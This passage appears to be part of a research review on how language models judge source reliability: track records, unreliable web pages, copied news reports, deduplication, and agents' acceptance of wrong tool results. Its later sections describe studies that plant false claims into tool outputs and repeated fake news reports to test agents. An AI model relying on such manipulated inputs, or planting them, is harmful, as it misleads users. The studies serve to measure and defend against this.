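To find out which ability was missing, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then update accordingly. The ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the models knew something about the outlets. Their updates correlated at only 0.089 with the published scores, but at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore discounted much more consistently by their own opinion of an outlet than by its actual reliability.

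The researchers conclude that both abilities are weak, since the ratings are only moderately accurate and 0.46 is far below 1. The size of each failure is harder to establish. Updates depend on so much besides the outlet that a score of 1 was unattainable, so comparing 0.46 with 1 makes the failure to use ratings look worse than it is. The score could also overstate how much the models use their ratings. The model gave its rating after reading the claim, so an absurd number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update, producing a correlation even in a model that knew nothing about the outlet. The prompt also told the models to update more for reliable sources, so the 0.46 does not measure how they behave without that instruction.

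### Exchanging two track records

A model needs no knowledge of real outlets if the prompt contains each source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional cases of this kind. In one, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Later checks confirmed 7 of 8 earlier reports from one observer and 4 of 8 from the other. The researchers ask which location the evidence supports better, then exchange the two track records, leave everything else alone and ask again. If the observers support answers A and B, the effect of the swap is

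share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

A model that ignores track records scores 0 points, and one that always follows the better source scores 100. In a separate call that never includes the model's other answers, the researchers ask the model which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports.

The table gives the results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last two columns come from related tests. One changes whether a report describes the situation before or after a trusted record, which should matter because a later record supersedes an earlier report. The other changes only the order of the claims in the text, which should make no difference. A negative value in this second test means the model favoured the claim it read last.

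| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
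| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All eight models could say which source had the better track record, but they didn't all use it to choose. When the researchers swapped the sources' records, GPT-6 Sol always changed its choice and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on the order of the text than on the records. Misreading the records doesn't explain the weak effects, which barely changed when the researchers kept only the cases in which a model had identified the better source both before and after the swap.

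Laplace's rule of succession puts the reliability of the two observers at 8/10 and 5/10. Their likelihood ratios are then 4 and 1, so with an even prior, the better observer has a 0.80 probability of being right. A model forced to choose should therefore side with that observer every time, which would give it a score of 100.

The prior may not be even, though. Each case also includes a trusted record of the situation at 10:00, while the question is about 14:00. Suppose the record puts the binder in the upper cabinet, and there is a 10% chance that somebody has since moved it to the lower one. If the better observer reports the lower cabinet, the odds that the binder is there rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 0.31, so the model should still answer "upper". Someone who thinks that binders rarely move could therefore give the same answer before and after the swap, so Zhang and colleagues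 don't mark these choices as right or wrong. The one-letter answer also doesn't show changes in confidence that are too small to alter the choice. A score of 0 is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it appears, although a model that took sources into account would probably change its answer in at least some of 300 cases.

The ability to identify the better source is also narrower than the 99.5% figure suggests. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.8-27B answered that the records were equal in at most 3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 did so in at least 99%. In a further test, Qwen3.8-27B stated both observers' exact counts correctly only 36% of the time. A model that can rank two records may still lack the numbers it needs to decide how much the difference matters. Adding the counts to the prompt raised the swap effect to 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B,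 but left it at 0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

The Qwen models answered without reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' default settings. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, reasoning removed most of the errors made by similar Qwen models, so it may explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. It is unlikely to explain all the variation in scores, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also used their providers' default settings and scored only 6.3 and 33.0.

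One of the models that ignored track records here relied heavily on them in another experiment. In Guan (2026), *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read a 20-week log of forecasts by two people in a fictional river village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated their credence in new forecasts of the river's level from 0 to 100. All six gave the better forecaster higher ratings, with gaps ranging from 15.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. The rule of succession gives the forecasters reliabilities of 19/22 and 11/22, or 0.86 and 0.50, so from an even prior the gap should be 36 points. By that standard, Qwen3.5-27B used the record slightly too much, and Llama-3.3-70B used it less than half as much as it should have.

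In Guan's study, the log is longer than the eight reports in the binder case, the models could reason briefly before answering, and they gave a rating, which can show a shift in belief that a forced choice would miss. Neither study tests which of these differences matters. Still, the result for Qwen3.5-27B shows that the model can use a track record.

Guan also tested how far models trust a source outside the subject of its track record. Five of the six models believed the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes too, such as whether goat pens were behind a recurring summer fever, but hardly more about spiritual causes. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of skill at explaining a fever, so some of the extra trust may be misplaced. An agent faces the same difficulty when a site that is excellent on one subject makes a claim about another.

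### Poor pages alone and beside better ones

Web pages rarely come with a track record, so an agent has to infer a source's reliability from its address and writing style. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could already know the answers. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan-fiction site, and each document had a matching web address. The prompts included a warning to discard untrustworthy sources.

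In the first task, a model saw a single unreliable source among 15 irrelevant documents and was asked a question, such as how large an agency's budget was. The right response was to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and the model had to give the reliable document's answer. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each containing a different fact, and had to include only the reliable document's fact. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable source in the second and third tasks was Britannica.

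| Model | Repeated fan fiction when it was the only source | Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two conflicted | Included fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 shows the contrast most clearly. It almost always preferred Britannica to a story when it had both, so it could recognise the better source and act on that. When it had only the story, it repeated the story's figure in 99.8% of cases. An agent that has opened only one search result is in the same position, because it has no better source to defer to.

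The argument for adopting a mediocre source's answer does not excuse these failures. A mediocre source is meant to report facts, but a fiction writer can invent a budget, so the figure in a story is barely evidence. The prompt had also told the models to abstain if they had no trustworthy source.

The invented documents probably made the conflicts easier to resolve, because an encyclopedia entry and a forum post look different. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated this task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Both articles read like news, and failures rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8% for GPT-4o and from 9.3% to 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's failure rate came from "I don't know" answers. When the researchers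 asked for an explanation, its responses typically rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still didn't give that article's answer.

Reasoning models did better overall, apparently because they could write down a judgement of each source and refer back to it. But they sometimes failed to apply that judgement later in their reasoning. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source. Its draft then mentioned a type of grant described only in the story, and the finished summary named the story's fictional grant programme. The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier. Within the open Gemma and Llama families, larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

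### Lower confidence in a weak source

An agent can also discount a source by adopting its answer but stating less confidence in it. *From Evidence to Belief* gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions with evidence from either a reputable authority or an anonymous post or individual. Both versions of the evidence supported the correct answer, so a model could reasonably accept it from either source and be more confident when it came from the authority. With the better source, accuracy sometimes fell even as stated confidence rose, which suggests that a reputable source can raise a model's confidence without making its answer correct. A language model wrote each version separately, so differences in wording may also have affected the results.

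The same paper tested explanations that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On 200 science questions, these explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%. Its average stated confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.99 when it read the original evidence. Accepting these answers with less confidence is close to what the evidence justifies. Across both models and all question sets, however, the researchers found no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence.

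Models can give new information less weight when it is attributed to an unnamed speaker. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday inferences and then one new sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 13 of them, "Someone said that" reduced the average shift in the expected direction by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction.

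The direction of this change is reasonable, since a stranger may be wrong. Its size can't be judged, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the belief. Some of the reduction came from models moving in the wrong direction, which the "someone said" wording made more likely in the seven configurations that formed the original test and its first extension. This differs from ordinary discounting, in which an unreliable report moves a belief less than a reliable one but usually in the same direction.

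### Whether hearsay explains the Learn2Discern results

Jhang's result gives some support to an objection to Learn2Discern. A user who says that Reuters gave the answer as 80 may have misremembered or made it up. A sensible model might therefore distrust every such remark, and its low source discernment would not mean that it had failed to use what it knows about outlets. An agent that has retrieved the page itself doesn't rely on a user's account of it.

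A rough calculation suggests that suspicion could explain only part of the result. Suppose two outlets are right 95% and 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user quotes them faithfully half the time and otherwise says yes or no at random. The user's reports are then right 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 72.5% of the time for the first outlet and 57.5% for the second. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, but it should still affect the answer.

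Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the objection on GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, with 2,000 combinations of question, claim and outlet for each model. In one new prompt, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a search result, with the outlet's name in front of it. If suspicion of the user had been the cause, source discernment should have risen with these prompts. For GPT-4.1-Mini, it was 0.029 with the original wording, 0.037 with the verified claim and 0.034 with the search result. For GPT-5-Mini, the figures were 0.023, 0.014 and 0.002. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the highest upper limit of the 95% confidence intervals was only 0.081.

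Hearsay therefore does not explain why these two small models fail to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The researchers did not repeat the check on GPT-5 or the other larger models, which might be better at distinguishing a remark from a search result. The supposed search result was also a single sentence stating the answer, without the author, date or surrounding text that would help in judging the reliability of a real page.

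## Repeated reports from one source

An agent that doubts a page can check whether other pages agree with it, but their agreement is good evidence only if their information comes from separate sources. Suppose five travel sites list a hotel as accepting dogs, and all five take their listings from one booking company. The agent has found only one report, repeated on five pages, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. Any mistake by the booking company will appear on all five sites.

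A copy repeats an earlier report without any new observation, even if somebody has reworded it. Three guests who each bring a dog to the hotel and write about their stay give independent reports. Many cases fall in between. If three travel writers each phone the hotel's receptionist, each may independently mishear the answer, but if the receptionist has the policy wrong, all three will get it wrong. The second and third reports are partly dependent on the first, so they add something, but less than independent reports would.

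Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were the same syndicated content bought by both outlets, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

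### What a second report from the same source adds

Shao and colleagues modelled partial dependence in two steps. A source first forms a reading of some yes-or-no fact, and this reading is right with probability a. Each report then passes the reading on, but flips it with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

They kept r at 0.65 and varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. At a correlation of 1, the reports never reverse the source's reading, so they are effectively copies and every error comes from the source. At 0, the source is always right and each report makes its own mistakes, so the reports are effectively independent even though they share a source.

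If three reports from one source all support a claim, their likelihood ratio is

(a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³) ÷ ((1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³)

In each bracket, one term covers the case where all three reports match the reading, and the other covers the case where all three reverse it. At a correlation of 0.3, a is about 0.75 and e about 0.20, which gives a ratio of 2.87, compared with 1.86 for one report and 6.4 for three independent reports. On a logarithmic scale, where independent reports add up, the three correlated reports are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones.

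| Correlation between errors | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three reports are worth | Justified belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of extra reports. At a correlation of 0.3, the source's reading is right only 75% of the time, so even an unlimited number of reports, which would reveal that reading exactly, can't raise the belief above 0.75. Three reports already bring it to 0.74.

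### Invented claims in several newspapers

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation of it. They attributed 80 false claims about invented people to invented news outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models had no other information, and when shown no report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims the models accepted when they had to answer true or false.

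| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three different wordings | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

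Accepting a claim after one report can be reasonable for a model with no knowledge of its own. But copies add no evidence, so a model should give the same answer after three copies as after one report. phi4 fails this test badly, as its acceptance rises from 21% to 90%. A reprint might add a little evidence, because an editor may check an agency story before reprinting it, but hardly enough to justify that increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so its acceptance had too little room to rise for the test to show how it treats copies.

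For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 0.64 to 0.76 was not statistically significant, but the forced choice may have hidden a larger effect. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies. With the same option, phi4's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 96%.

The number of outlets also affected the two smaller models' answers. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried one outlet's name. Both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, and only part of phi4's drop came from answers that exceeded the length limit.

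Rewording the reports raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to 100%. An increase is defensible because journalists who worked separately would use different words, but anyone with a language model can reword a story. Even with a note that the three versions were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97% and phi4 99%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note about identical copies. It accepted about 64% of the claims after a single report and should have accepted about as many with the note if it counted three copies as one report, but it accepted none. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. The overreaction was much smaller when the model could answer "unsure", which it did for 89% of claims after a single report and for every claim with the note.

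When a table of each report's outlet and original agency story replaced the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate was almost the same, at 1%. The table lowered acceptance more than the note did for Gemini 2.5 Flash (to 49%) and Llama 3.2 (to 42%), and neither affected phi4. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

### Repetition against a more credible source

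Nothing in those prompts contradicted the repeated claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested repetition against a conflicting source in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or event, which disagreed on one detail, and a multiple-choice question about that detail. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the names of invented sources. Models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

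They then printed a social media account's table twice and the government's table once. All 13 models now favoured the account's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Printing the same table under two different accounts shifted the preference by 34 points. Putting both account names above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version.

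A second account deserves some weight because it might be a separate witness, but repeating a table from the same account should add no extra weight. The models responded in nearly the opposite way. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference. Fine-tuning one small model to discount repetition worked better. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and answered without reasoning first.

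### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Repetition is harder to spot in research, because one clinical trial can produce several papers with different text and different results. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and four small open models in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the model began with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

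When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which of the two papers came from an independent study, it was right in all 10 calls. In 5 separate calls, they added the later STRIVE paper and asked the model to assess the claim, and it marked the paper as independent corroboration every time. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. GPT-5.5 discounted exact copies of a text but not new texts from the same trial. Qwen3-4B showed the same gap in two of the three cases and Ministral-3-8B in one.

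Three medical claims are a small sample, even with repeated calls, and many outputs from the smaller models were invalid. The error occurred in a single field of a structured answer, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 became too confident. A later analysis can add real detail, so some increase in support may be right. The comparison question also prompted the model to consider where each paper came from, which the assessment did not. In the kidney case, when the prompt stated the general rule about dependent studies, GPT-5.5 no longer made the error in any of the five calls, but Qwen3-4B still did.

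Some models respond to a shared origin when the prompt describes it. Zhang and colleagues, who swapped the track records of two observers, also varied how many reports supported an answer and where they came from. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating one report changed the share of choices by 2.0 percentage points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed it by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed it by a further 58.7. The separate observation had an effect of 75.0 points in GPT-5.4 and 42.3 in GPT-6 Sol. The Qwen model correctly responded least to repetition and most to the separate observation, even though it almost entirely ignored track records.

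The effect of independence depends on what else is in the prompt. In a related test, the researchers varied independence together with track records and the quality of the current evidence. The effect stayed at 70.2 points in GPT-5.4 but was only 8.7 in Qwen3.5-27B and 0.7 in GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had followed track records every time in the earlier swap, so it may have relied on them here too.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

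If a model can't reliably discount copies, software can remove them first. Metales and colleagues tried this with a model that decides which news claims a second model should learn. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. In most tests, each false claim appeared in an original article and ten copies or rewrites. Software then sorted the articles into groups of apparent copies, and the first model saw either every report or only the earliest from each group. The table shows the share of claims it accepted.

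| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True claims | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

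The software used two tests to detect copied articles. The first looked for shared sequences of five words. In a separate check, this test caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. The second test measured the share of names, numbers and quotations in a later article that were missing from the earlier one. A rewrite usually keeps these details, so a low share suggests a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent articles.

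The word-sequence test is much worse at finding ordinary dependence between journalists. Reporters who work from the same agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, and the test caught only 17% of such pairs of articles. It also can't detect when two sources agree on a lie without copying each other. The results for copied articles look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers had used the same test to find those groups of copies, but this doesn't affect the results for rewrites.

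One missed copy can undo much of the benefit, because the model then sees two reports that appear to be separate. If the software catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57. With generated rewrites, the misses tended to cluster in the same few articles, so the software caught every copy of a lie more often than this calculation suggests.

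Removing copies reduces Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims more than phi4's, apparently because repetition had led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as false ones. In an earlier simulation, the method helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model usually accepts a single report. Removal also discards evidence when the reports are only partly dependent. With three agreeing reports at r = 0.65 and a correlation of 0.3, dropping two of them lowers the justified belief from 0.74 to 0.65.

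### Grouping records from one source

Grouping keeps the extra text but presents everything from one source as a single item. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B four 40-word passages from one document, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. The probability of the answer that the passages supported was 10 to 33 percentage points higher when they appeared as four records. Retrieval software that cuts a long page into several excerpts can therefore make one source look like many.

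Grouping too much also distorts the answer. When the researchers merged passages from four separate sources into one record, the probability fell by 9 to 32 points. Some of these effects came from the extra headings that four records need. In a stricter test, where both versions had the same headings and total length, the probability still fell in all 16 comparisons, but by 0.6 to 13 points.

The direction of the effect was less consistent with fictional products. Splitting four differently written versions of one marketing brief into separate records raised support for the product by 27 points in Phi-4-mini and 18 in Qwen3-8B, but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-8B, merging four independent records lowered support by 41 points in one text order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. Averaging the two orders obscures these large effects.

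Someone also has to group the reports by origin. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover these groups from the text alone, because the same text can have different origins. For example, two sites that print "dogs welcome" may have copied one listing or asked the hotel separately.

Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, one on early HIV treatment and one on lung cancer, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from 4 of 5 calls to none. The model still credited the independent trial every time, so it was not simply discounting every second paper. Ministral-3-8B went from 5 errors to none in the lung cancer case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every call with or without the labels.

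Shao and colleagues found that merely listing reports under their sources, instead of in order of arrival, hardly changed the average error of four commercial models. At a correlation of 0.3, the new layout made GPT-6 Luna slightly more accurate and Claude Haiku 5.5 slightly less accurate.

### Counting each source once

A developer can also tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction in 2,976 cases, each with two sources that gave three reports apiece. The prompt stated the prior, the reliability of a report, how the reports arose and the correlation between their errors. The researchers scored the model's probability by its squared distance from the exact posterior. In one version, they also told the model to use only each source's earliest report and treat it as right with probability r.

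This rule is correct when the reports are copies of each other and too cautious otherwise. If all six reports agree and the prior is even, the rule gives a belief of 0.78. That belief is justified when the correlation between reports is 1, but at a correlation of 0 the justified belief is 0.98. The table shows how much the instruction reduced each model's squared error, so a negative number means the instruction made the answers worse.

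| Model | Answers without the instruction | Error reduction at correlation 0 | Error reduction at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost exactly right | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Almost exactly right | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Too much weight on agreeing reports | −0.030 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Too close to the prior | 0.014 | 0.003 |

Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two cases. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly and so reproduced its error. The resulting squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.21 in the probability, which is a substantial loss of accuracy.

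Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three agreeing copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, the mistake the instruction is meant to correct. The instruction made the model's answers worse at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and better at 0.6 and 1. The model followed the instruction about equally often at 0 and 1, so a change in compliance does not explain the reversal. As the correlation rose, the answers the model gave without the instruction became less accurate, and the answers the instruction calls for became more accurate.

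GPT-6 Luna gained at a correlation of 0, where the rule is least accurate, because its own answers were even worse. Its small gain at a correlation of 1 could be due to chance. At a correlation of 0, it matched the rule in only one of the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, but on average its departures from the rule were toward the correct answer. A developer therefore can't judge the instruction by checking whether the model follows it.

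Some of the difference between models may come from reasoning, which was on at a low setting for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and off for the other two. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write out its working before answering. In a later run with a prompt that forbade this, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

Using each source's earliest report also adds error. If a source's reports split two to one, the two that disagree cancel out and the majority side should get the weight of one report. But a third of the time the earliest report is the one in the minority, and the rule then counts the source for the minority side. Shao and colleagues calculated that using each source's majority instead would cut the rule's error from 0.045 to 0.019 at a correlation of 0, and from 0.024 to 0.005 at 0.3. They did not give the models this version.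 Counting all six reports as independent has an error of 0.009 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.030 at 1, so the majority rule is better unless the reports are close to independent.

The researchers also tested a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It never raised any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002 at any correlation, but it also helped little, reducing error by at most 0.0017 on average across the models.

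An agent on the web isn't told how correlated its reports are. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 treated three agreeing reports at a correlation of 0.3 as worth 1.86 independent ones, still close to the correct 1.70. But the prompt still gave the prior and each report's reliability, which an agent would have to estimate. For real systems, they suggest asking the model questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the squared errors. A developer would keep the instruction only if it reduced the error enough to justify including it, and would repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt.

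## Which wrong tool results agents accept

An agent with a single report may know nothing about the report's source or the observations behind it, but it can still consider whether the reported value makes sense. A value is extreme if it lies far outside the usual range, like a hotel with 3,000 rooms. It is implausible if it could hardly be true, like a beach resort that opened in 1296. It contradicts the agent's knowledge if the agent remembers something else, such as 1971 where the page gives 1973. A value can have one of these properties without the others, since a few hotels do have thousands of rooms and 1973 is an ordinary year for a hotel to open.

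Bayes' rule shows how much such doubts should count. Let r again be how often the source is right. Let p be the probability, before the agent reads the page, that the reported value is the true one, and let q be the probability that a mistaken page would give that value. The source correctly reports the value with probability r × p and wrongly reports it with probability (1 − r) × q, so

odds that the report is right = r/(1 − r) × p/q

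The first factor is the reliability of the source and the second is the plausibility of the value. If wrong values look like true values, p equals q and the report is right with probability r, as with the ten candidate opening years in the earlier example. Suppose instead that r is 0.9, 1 hotel in 100,000 opened in 1296, and 1 mistaken page in 1,000 gives that year because somebody scrambled the digits of 1962. The odds that the date is correct are then 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, a probability of about 8%, so the agent should reject the date even though the source is usually right.

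A conflict with the agent's memory affects the same factor. The surer the agent is of 1971, the smaller p becomes for 1973, but q doesn't change, because a page's mistakes don't depend on what the agent remembers.

### Errors of different sizes in one document

Early research on conflicts between a model's memory and the text it reads had mixed results. Xie (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accept coherent, convincing evidence against what they remember, but favour their memory when some of the evidence agrees with it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how models' responses depend on the size of the error in a document. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first without help and then with a document containing the answer. They altered the answers in the documents, multiplying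 most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replacing names with a similar real name, an invented one or a comical one.

The model adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the model's own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

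Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their first answer, measured by the probability they gave to its words. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models are right to follow the document less as their confidence rises, but the decline is gradual. If the probabilities matched the models' accuracy and all documents were equally reliable, an ideal model would follow the document until its confidence exceeded the document's reliability, then switch to keeping its first answer.

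When the model's first answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. When the first answer was wrong and the document was right, all six models kept their own answer only 4 to 7% of the time. The prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer, which probably made them rely on the document more in both cases.

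Wu and colleagues then tried a correction that ranks the model's confidence with and without the document against its usual confidence in each situation, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. In GPT-4o, wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% of all cases to 10.7%, while wrongly keeping the first answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test had about as many conflicts where the document was wrong as conflicts where the first answer was wrong. At these rates, the correction reduces the total number of such errors only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts, so with a good search engine it could easily increase them.

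### Planted errors in three tools

In ClashEval, the model received a document it had not requested. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that called tools themselves. Most were small or mid-sized, and they came from the Qwen3, Gemini, Gemma 4, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. The researchers let each tool run, changed only the part of its output relevant to the answer, and returned the altered output to the agent.

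The web search test used 418 factual questions and three kinds of planted false answer. Plausible answers were real values that had once been correct or were easily confused with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. Invented answers were names that belong to nobody, such as Teslan Fengrave, or impossible numbers, such as the year 54543. Unrelated answers were correct answers to different questions, so a page might give "11" as the name of the chancellor.

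The second tool was a sub-agent that summarised papers and novels. The researchers either replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, described the network as based on convolution instead of attention. The third tool ran the agent's Python code on 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers scaled every number in the output up or down by a fixed factor. They also reversed the sign in half the problems.

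The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, counting only runs in which the agent received that content. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
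|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or impossible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

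In search, the agents accepted plausible invented answers much more often than unrelated ones, perhaps because a model can reject a number as the name of a chancellor but can't rule out that someone unfamiliar took office after its training ended. The lower rate for added claims in summaries is harder to interpret, because an agent that shortens a summary has to leave something out and may drop the false claim only to save space.

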